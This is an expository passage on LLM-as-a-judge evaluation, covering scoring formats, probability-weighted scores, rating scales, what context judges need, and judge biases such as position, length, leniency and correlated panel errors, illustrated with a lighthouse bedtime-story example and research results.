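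>
> Story: (the program inserts the story here)
>
> Quote the words that decide the answer and explain your answer in one sentence. Then write YES or NO alone on the last line.

For the story with the two cups, a good reply would quote the detail about the cups, explain that the keeper is hoping for company, and end with YES. A short script then reads the last line and records 1 for YES or 0 for NO. A model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so an explanation written before the verdict can influence it rather than only justify it afterwards.

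Sometimes the code can't find a verdict in the judge's reply, for example because the judge wrote "mostly yes". *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of requirements in long conversations, counts unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones when it tests possible judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), some prompts exceeded a judge's length limit, and some judges refused to score reports touching on criminal law. The paper counts all of these as errors. Leaving out cases with no verdict gives a higher pass rate than counting them as failures, as with questions that a judge can't assess.

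### Scoring one output, comparing two or ranking several

The lighthouse prompt asks about a single story, but a judge can also read several outputs together.

| Form | What the judge returns | Suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one output (pointwise) | A yes or no, or a score | Finding out whether an output meets its specification | Small differences between outputs with the same score |
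| Comparing two (pairwise) | The better output, or a tie | Choosing between two models or two drafts | Whether either output is acceptable |
| Ranking several (listwise) | An order from best to worst | Picking one draft out of many | Whether any is acceptable, and how far apart they are |

A specification sets a standard that doesn't depend on what another model wrote, so a judge checking for a match should mostly score one output at a time. Suppose two lighthouse stories both exceed the specified word limit, one at 400 words and the other at 170, and the longer one also has a pirate villain that the specification rules out. A judge that has to choose will rightly pick the shorter story, even though it also fails the specification. If a company reports that its new model won 70% of such comparisons, readers can't tell whether the model meets the specification nine times in ten or never. The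 evaluator can avoid this by first checking each story against the requirements and then comparing only the ones that pass.

Comparisons are more useful when a requirement is a matter of degree. If the parent asks for a story that is "as funny as possible", there is no pass mark, and choosing the funnier of two stories is easier than deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. The evaluator should run every comparison in both orders, because some judges favour an answer based on its position.

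How well each form works also depends on the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. GPT-4o picked the right answer in up to 90.5% of pairs when it compared the two directly and up to 88.0% when it scored them separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a much smaller model, did better with separate scores on another set of pairs, at 81.6% against 75.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be stronger to make use of two answers at once. They also had judges read both answers but score each one separately, which recovered much of the accuracy that smaller models had lost in direct comparison.

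A judge can rank ten drafts in a single call, whereas comparing them in pairs takes 45 calls, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The ranking prompt has to hold all ten drafts, which is easy with bedtime stories but hard with long reports.

Scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may give two stories a 4 each, then prefer one of them when comparing them directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes much of this inconsistency to the usual way of reading a score, which keeps only the most likely number and discards the probabilities the model assigned to the others.

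### G-Eval and the probability-weighted score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the next token is a rating, the model might give 3 a probability of 0.60 and 4 a probability of 0.30. If it then writes 3, the program that called the model normally receives the 3 without the probabilities.

G-Eval, the method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced, uses the other probabilities as well. The evaluator writes a short introduction to the task and defines one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The model then writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, it wrote that the judge should find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. These steps go into the prompt with the article, the summary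 and a form that has a blank for the rating. The final score is the average of the possible ratings $r$, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{r} r \cdot P(r)$$

Here are made-up probabilities for two lighthouse stories, rated from 1 to 5 for how well they show the keeper's loneliness:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
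| Story A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.35 |
| Story B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.60 |

For story A, the sum is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.35. The usual method would give the stories equal scores, while the weighted score puts A well ahead. Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent such ties. They had noticed that one rating, such as 3, often dominated, and that models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

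OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked for each rating 20 times with random sampling switched on, and used the share of replies that gave each rating as an estimate of its probability. For the two stories above, 20 samples would leave a standard error of about 0.15 on each score, enough to separate 3.35 from 2.60 but not from 3.15.

On SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. The best earlier method, UniEval, reached 0.474, and ROUGE reached at most 0.205. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4 itself, since the correlation was still 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.502 without the probabilities. The probabilities mattered more for GPT-3.5, whose correlation fell from 0.401 to 0.346 without them. For GPT-4, Kendall's tau rose from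 0.418 to 0.446 when the probabilities were removed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how tau treats ties. SummEval's ratings measure general quality more than match to a user's specification, and current judges are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023.

Other tests support using the probabilities more strongly than those small gains do. Wang and colleagues compared the weighted mean with the most likely rating in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, and the mean was more accurate in 92. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied for 17% of the pairs in one test set. The weighted mean was higher for the right answer in 72% of those pairs.

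They also found that asking for an explanation first can remove most of the benefit of the weighted mean, because a model that has written out its reasoning tends to put nearly all the probability on one rating. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the weighted mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely rating. The effect was small for GPT-4o (87.4% to 88.0%), and the smaller judges did worse without an explanation when choosing the better of two answers.

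Newer models that reason at length before answering show mixed results too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 0.576 to 0.525, although it helped on some tasks. In trade-off experiments by Pan and colleagues, where judges had to follow an exact rule, reasoning almost eliminated a different error. An evaluator may also want an explanation even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a person can check a quotation much faster than a bare number.

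For a yes/no requirement scored 1 or 0, the weighted score is the probability of YES. A judge that gives YES a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 both return "met", but the first verdict is worth rechecking. The probability isn't necessarily the chance that the verdict is right. On a longer scale, very different probabilities can produce the same weighted mean. A judge that divides its probability equally between 1 and 5 gets the same 3.00 as one that puts it all on 3.

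### Choosing a rating scale

Evaluators who want more than a yes or no have to choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured how well the models' average score agreed with the people's average, using the version of the intraclass correlation that penalizes differences in strictness as well as in ranking.

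| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The shortest scale did best overall, but it only slightly outperformed the 100-point scale, and the 10-point scale did best on open-ended answers. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the figures in the lower rows are rough. Agreement also depends much less on the scale than on the type of task. On the shortest scale, it was about 0.9 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and little more than 0.5 for open-ended answers.

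Other evidence favors coarse scales but doesn't establish which is best. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which a GPT-4 judge's scores out of 10 separated only three levels of human ratings, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The paper therefore has its own judge choose among 0, 1 and 2. But *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of a small judge and a dataset, and each range came first at least once. It recommends reporting both the range and the method used to read the score.

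Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable either. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. Mistral-7B's scores agreed almost perfectly across scales when it judged toxicity (0.97), but agreement was 0.48 when it judged open-ended answers. A team that changes from a five-point to a ten-point scale mid-project can't simply double the old scores.

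### What the judge has to see

The judge in the lighthouse example can check the word limit, the narrator and the loneliness only if its prompt includes the request or a question based on it. Many systems leave out some of what the judge needs. For example, a company might keep some of its rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see, but send the judge only the user's message and the answer.

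In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of such omissions. On seven public datasets, they kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied only the material the judge received. In one example, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information. A judge that received only this answer reported no errors in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

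Three LLM judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Having the document affected accuracy far more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

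A judge doesn't need all of the source material if it gets the relevant part. In another test, the judge saw only the source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a source that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

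Information missing from the judge's prompt does more harm when a system acts on the judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 responses that two small models wrote for IFEval, a benchmark with requirements that code can check. A judge commented on each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and the code checked the requirements again. In one version of the test, the judge saw only the response, not the requirements.

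| Feedback to the writing model | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Before any revision) | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that had seen the requirements | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The uninformed comments led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. With only an instruction to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331, the judge had wrongly criticized 185, and changes made for other reasons broke the remaining 146. When the process was repeated on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

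Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic case than hiding the user's whole request from the judge. They showed the judge the request but removed every requirement about format, length and wording, as if those were in a system prompt the judge couldn't see. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The harm also appeared with a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger writing models might ignore more of the bad advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

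The informed judge's lead over a bare instruction to revise is too small to show that its comments helped. On the same subset, telling the model its score from 1 to 5 raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 points, while written comments and the bare instruction each raised it by 5.9. The model can't tell from a score which requirement failed, and nearly two thirds of the responses got a 5 anyway.

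All three researchers work for a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions in advance. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The record is in the company's private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it. The failed predictions mostly count against the theory that Kumar and colleagues use to explain their results. They measured the damage from uninformed feedback directly, and it recurred in repeated runs.

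### Reference answers and rubrics in the prompt

Showing a judge a correct answer can mislead it when many different answers are correct. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find false sentences in news summaries. With the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. When they added a good human-written summary as a reference, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618 because the judge flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. They attribute this to the judge treating anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even when it was in the article. For questions with a single right answer, the judge did better with the reference than with the source material (0.919 against 0.852).

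A bedtime story is much more like the summary. A judge given the story about the two cups as a model answer might mark down a story in which the keeper waves at boats, which is the mistake BLEU makes. The short examples in the lighthouse prompt are less likely to cause this mistake because they show the difference between a yes and a no rather than what the whole story should look like.

Chen and colleagues tested references and rubrics on long outputs, which averaged more than 9,000 tokens and included research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. Eight judges scored, compared or ranked them, and Chen and colleagues measured how often the results matched experts' judgements. These are the averages, leaving out creative writing, for which there were no references:

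| What the judge received besides the request and the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.526 |
| A rubric | 0.554 |
| A reference | 0.587 |
| Both | 0.579 |

About three quarters of the gain from references came from one task, in which the judge only had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct. Accuracy on that task rose from 0.549 to 0.817. Rubrics raised accuracy most on one set of research reports (from 0.548 to 0.708) but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. They made almost no difference on creative writing, where the judges agreed with people about which of two pieces was better 57.7% of the time without a rubric and 57.8% with one. Guessing would give 50%. People's preferences in that task depended on style, creativity and emotional effect, so the result is weak evidence about whether a rubric helps a judge check stated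 requirements.

An overall score for a long output can also hide a failure to answer the request. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed the software at length but had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87. A separate question about the orientation would at least have made the judge look for those sentences.

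### Judges trained for the job

Most of the judges described so far are general models that follow a prompt. A *fine-tuned judge* is a model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on examples of judgements. It costs less to run, and an evaluator who has a copy can keep using the same version.

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent LLM judge built to check whether a response matches the user's request. The team started with 55,000 requests from real users and collected two responses to each from a pool of 15 models. They trained one model to turn a request into a checklist. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote several critiques of each response, with an explanation and a 1 or 0 for every checklist item. Two more models filtered out faulty critiques, and code measured lengths because language models count badly. A verdict went into the training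 data only if at least 75% of the critiques agreed on it. When people checked 353 of these verdicts, 96% were correct.

The judge first learned to imitate the surviving critiques. It then trained on pairs of critiques that differed only where one had a wrong verdict, so that it learned from the mistake and not from incidental differences in wording. The judge answers a whole checklist in one pass, which takes less compute than a separate call for each requirement. The score is the share of requirements met. Wen and colleagues report that the judge beat o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro on four tests of checking whether instructions were followed.

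Fine-tuning a model to judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge better than a general model. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) compared eight existing fine-tuned judges with four general models on four benchmarks, most of which ask which of two answers is better. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general model, had a better average rank than all eight fine-tuned judges. One of those judges, Skywork-Critic-70B, was right 90.5% of the time on one benchmark and 65.8% on another.

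Qian and colleagues at Amazon trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on records of several models discussing which answer was better. It came first on all four benchmarks, though the comparison didn't include the strongest general models of 2026. It scored 74.5% on the benchmark where Skywork-Critic had scored 65.8%, and further training on a few hundred labelled examples of similar tasks raised its score to 77.9%.

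## Errors that LLM judges make repeatedly

Fine-tuned judges and general models both make some errors consistently in the same direction, so averaging over many outputs doesn't remove them. For example, judges in the trade-off tests by Pan and colleagues named winners that the rubric didn't support. Most other errors of this kind don't involve weighing criteria.

### Which output comes first

Suppose a company compares lighthouse stories from its current model with stories from a new model that is equally good. In 30% of the pairs, the stories are so close that the judge picks whichever it reads first. If the new model's story always comes first, the new model wins those 30% and half of the other 70%, for a total of 65%.

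The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. This removes the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of judgments and can leave few verdicts. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in four languages. In Swahili, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs, yet on average it barely favoured either position. It must have picked the first answer both times in some pairs and the second answer both times in others, so an evaluator who only counted how often the first answer won would have missed the problem.

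*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the effect also varied with the difference in quality between the two answers, but not with the difference in length.

### Where a score stands in the list

Scoring one story at a time avoids that problem but not a related one. A prompt that lists five scores with their descriptions is in effect a multiple-choice question, and models can favour certain places in a list of options. Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges by rearranging the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge without a preference would then choose every place 20% of the time. These are some of the results on SummEval's news summaries:

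| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

No single order suits every judge, since some favour the top of the list and others the bottom. Shorter lists don't solve the problem either. With only two options, Gemma-3-27B's preference was equivalent to choosing one place about 59% of the time. (The options were descriptions of a low and a high score, so a plain yes/no question might behave differently.)

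When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale, which is another reason to ask one question per prompt.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left its order-based preference at 99% of its original strength. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third. Averaging over shuffled lists cancels it, and random shuffles worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement that ten gave. However, cancelling the preference doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Compared with asking ten times in the same order, ten balanced orders detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in only eight of 12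 combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.083.

Xu and colleagues also report that rearranging the options changed which of four answers ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. A preference for certain positions can't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any such preference and still changed its top choice for 21% to 38% of prompts. Broken ties probably account for some of the changes, since averaging ten readings separates answers that had tied on a whole number.

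Some judges favour particular numbers wherever they appear. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five small models for random integers. A model without favourites would give every number the same probability, $U$. If it gives the number $y$ a probability of $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ instead, the correction is:

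$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P(y)\left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

$P(y)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $y$ for a real text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When the request for random numbers included the judging instructions, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, it rose from 0.130 to 0.138, less than the 0.156 reached by an older method that measures the model's bias on a blank input. Asato and colleagues used human scores to choose $\lambda$, so the correction needs some of them.

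### Longer text

Longer texts often get higher scores, but that doesn't prove that the judge is rewarding length itself. If the specification asks for a story that shows a character's loneliness, a longer story has more chances to show it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 constructed answers to science questions, for which the right scores were known in advance. The number of sentences in an answer correlated with the right score at 0.63, so even a perfect judge would have tended to give longer answers higher scores.

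A better test is to add text that contributes nothing and see whether the verdict changes. In *BabelJudge*, the same way of padding answers with redundant text fooled the judge 7.5% of the time in English and 25.0% in Hindi. A judge that resists padding in one language may therefore need testing again in another.

LLM judges don't always prefer longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Each model worked at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six writers and six judges. Within a question, length correlated with score at 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison across the writers showed no reward for length itself. The judges had an official scoring standard, which suggests that a remedy when checking specifications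 is to ask about one requirement at a time and have the judge quote the words that meet it, because padding doesn't supply a better quotation.

### Familiar text

Judges can also prefer text that they or closely related models wrote. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 explanation based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, and judges tend to prefer predictable text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes research that links the preference to how familiar the text is, as well as to which model family wrote it.

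Testing whether judges favour text from their own model family requires two judges and two writers, because a judge may be lenient towards everyone and one writer may be better than the other. Suppose judge A passes 90% of family A's stories and 84% of family B's, while judge B passes 86% of family A's and 85% of family B's. Judge A's pass rate is four points higher than judge B's on family A's stories and one point lower on family B's. The five-point difference between those gaps is the two judges' combined favouritism, with general leniency and real differences between the stories removed.

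Lin found no same-family preference between the GPT and Claude models, but exam questions with official answers leave little room for taste, so the result may not carry over to stories. A common precaution is to use a judge from another company. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) excludes every case where the judge and the writing model come from the same provider. This removes the obvious conflict, but if judges prefer text because it is familiar, another company's model trained on similar text could have the same preference.

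### Different scores for the same text

An LLM judge normally picks each token partly at random, so it can give the same text a score of 3 in one run and 4 in the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times on identical prompts and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha. For judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3-32B reached only 0.56 and gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

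More recent judges vary less, though not uniformly. For *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim had five of them score part of their material three times. The table shows how often two runs gave different scores:

| Judge | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Medical answers, criterion met or not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
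| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |

Every judge was steadier on the yes/no task, partly because there are fewer scores to move between.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy on the faithfulness task from 79.4% to 80.6%. If its errors had been independent from run to run, a majority of three would have reached roughly 89%, so most of the errors must have recurred each time. Another option is to switch off random sampling. The resulting drops in accuracy (79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen) were about as small as the ordinary differences between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier say that switching it off hurts accuracy.

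An LLM judge's verdicts can change when the same prompt is rerun, even at temperature zero, but rewording the prompt is a harder test. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, used GPT-4.1 to decide whether later papers had answered a research question. Two reruns at temperature zero matched the first run on 96.7% and 93.3% of questions, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, but keeping their definitions, lowered it to 0.57.

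### Stable and wrong

Repeating a judgement only removes the part of the error that changes. If a judge scores $b$ points too high on average and its scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average over $k$ runs is:

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Llama-3-8B, one of Tiwari's two small judges, scored answers 23 points too high, but its scores varied between runs by only about 0.28 points. Averaging three runs would reduce that variation to about 0.16 points but wouldn't reduce the 23-point error. The nine human raters agreed almost perfectly (an average correlation of 0.97), so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. These were 2024 judges scoring the output of a very weak model, and current judges should do better, but averaging their runs still wouldn't remove any consistent bias.

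A judge's scores can even be stable across runs because it isn't distinguishing between texts. Lin gives the example of a judge that scores everything 0.85. Lin's judges varied least between runs on the questions with the least scoring guidance, where they gave every answer much the same mark. An evaluator can guard against this by checking whether scores differ between obviously good and obviously bad outputs.

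### Leniency

Tiwari's judges were also lenient, as LLM judges often are. Lenient judges can miss violations of explicit requirements or give high marks to fluent replies that are out of character. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the ratings of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale when they scored single answers without a reference, and suggests that most answers look strong in isolation.

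LLM judges are most clearly too lenient when a question has a right answer and they aren't given it. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels showed that the changes were generally right. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a judge without the answer in effect has to solve the problem itself and compare, so its grading is limited by its ability to solve the problem.

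*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports figures for a strong recent judge and a small one on questions about solar cells. About a fifth of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Saw the reference | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share it marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
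| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the reference, Opus wrongly passed many outputs and wrongly failed many others, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. An overall pass rate can therefore look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The small model was lenient and tripled the apparent success rate.

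In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small LLM judges rate answers known to be right or wrong, and found that the judges separated the two less clearly when the prompt didn't include the correct answer. Right answers averaged 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32 without it, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when it was included.

A bedtime story has no single reference answer, and supplying one good story as a reference can make the judging worse, as it did for news summaries in tests by Kumar and colleagues. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports the same problem for Kev-4B, a small "decision model" meant as a fast replacement for an LLM judge. Its accuracy on precise instruction-following was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

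Lin found that removing the scoring criteria made no measurable difference when judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well inflated scores by 0.074 of full marks and lowered the intraclass correlation between judges from 0.888 to 0.628. Lin never tested the criteria without the official answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checklist helps when there is no official answer, as when checking a story.

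Leniency is most harmful when the criteria describe faults, because a lenient judge overlooks the errors it was asked to find. On the Arabic benchmark, four of five leading judges were more lenient than human experts, and most of the rubric listed errors to look for.

Evaluators can estimate a judge's leniency by giving it outputs that should fail. Mao gave GPT-4.1 papers retrieved for a different research question, which could not answer the one being judged. The judge still reported relevant progress for 20% of questions, compared with 74% when the papers had been retrieved for the right question. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, includes three controls for each case: the model solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. For the lighthouse specification, an evaluator could use a story about a cheerful baker. If the judge marks the lonely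 lighthouse keeper as present in that story, its other passes are weak evidence that a text meets the specification.

Some apparent leniency occurs only because the judge mixes up what "yes" means. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested a criterion that an answer meets by *not* asking the user for more information. Given a reply consisting only of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Wording the criterion so that "yes" is the good answer, as in "Is the story free of villains?", lowers the risk. Testing the judge on a few examples written to fail will show whether it applies the criterion correctly.

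### Other opinions in the prompt

A judge's prompt sometimes includes more than the specification and the output. For example, when several models discuss a task before one of them answers, the prompt may include the whole discussion. Guerra and colleagues tested whether such additions affect ratings by having six judges rate the same answers both alone and with replies attributed to six named people. The replies were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed.

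On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, correct replies nearly doubled the odds that Mistral-7B would rate an answer above any given level, and wrong replies nearly halved them. The replies had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, correct replies lowered the odds and wrong replies raised them. The study doesn't explain why the models differed. Mistral may have treated the replies as evidence, while these last four may have rated the answer by comparing it with them.

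The simplest remedy is to leave other people's opinions out of the judge's prompt, so that they can't influence its rating. If an evaluator thinks the discussion is useful, the judge can rate the answer first without it and then with it, so that any change is visible. Guerra and colleagues haven't yet tested whether telling a judge to ignore the discussion helps. The prompt still needs the specification and the source material, since Kumar and colleagues showed how badly judges do without them.

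Judges can also rely too much on the reference they are given. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes a test in which judges assessed the values that models pass to software tools. Changing only the value named in the reference, from right to wrong, lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. Lee et al. (2026) found a different failure in question answering, where scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The two results are compatible if judges trust a reference mainly on matters they know nothing about, but references need to be checked whether or not that explanation is right.

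### Why a panel repeats its members' errors

Evaluators often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of violations. If they miss them independently, a majority vote misses only 21.6%. If they all miss the same ones, it still misses 30%. For scores on a scale, let each judge's error have variance $\sigma^2$ and let any two judges' errors correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the average error of $k$ judges is then:

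$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half.

LLM judges' errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one decision model made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the median of the three never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. That comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same items to pick the best one. A panel can still be a sensible protection against choosing a bad judge, since nobody knows in advance which one is best.

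A panel of judges is more useful against errors that its members don't share. *GPBam* takes the median of judges from three developers so that one unusually strict or generous judge can't move the result far. But the median doesn't help when the judges rely on the same faulty material. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives the example of a reference that omits a correct answer, so every judge using it will mark that answer down. For exam answers with an official standard, Lin found that reliability stayed flat as the number of judges increased from two to six.

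### Making judges agree with each other

When LLM judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether rewording the rubric until the judges agree also brings their judgments closer to people's.

The five judges in the table of repeated runs above scored 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 medical items from HealthBench and 360 replies from the USR collection of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an editor, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into single clauses and used HealthBench's 34 criteria as they were. The judges applied all 75 clauses and criteria to a fifth of the material. The editor then rewrote the ones that had divided the judges most, with examples that all the judges had passed and examples that all had failed. No human label influenced the choice or the wording. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.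 The judges then scored the remaining material with each version of the rubric.

| Effect of rewriting the disputed clauses | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges, against the original rubric | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Agreement among judges, against the control | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Agreement with people, against the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

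The first two rows show differences in Krippendorff's alpha. The last row uses Kendall's tau, F1 and Spearman's rho, in that order. Only the two SummEval gains in agreement among judges met the standard Han and Kim set in advance, which was a difference of at least 0.05 with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The change in agreement with SummEval's experts could be anywhere from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely.

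The likely reason is that disagreement shows where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading people had in mind. Suppose five judges are split over whether the gull that steals the keeper's sandwich is a villain. If an editor wrote that any character who takes something without asking is a villain, all five would fail the story, but the parent, who doesn't mind the gull, would disagree with them. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and asking people how to resolve them.

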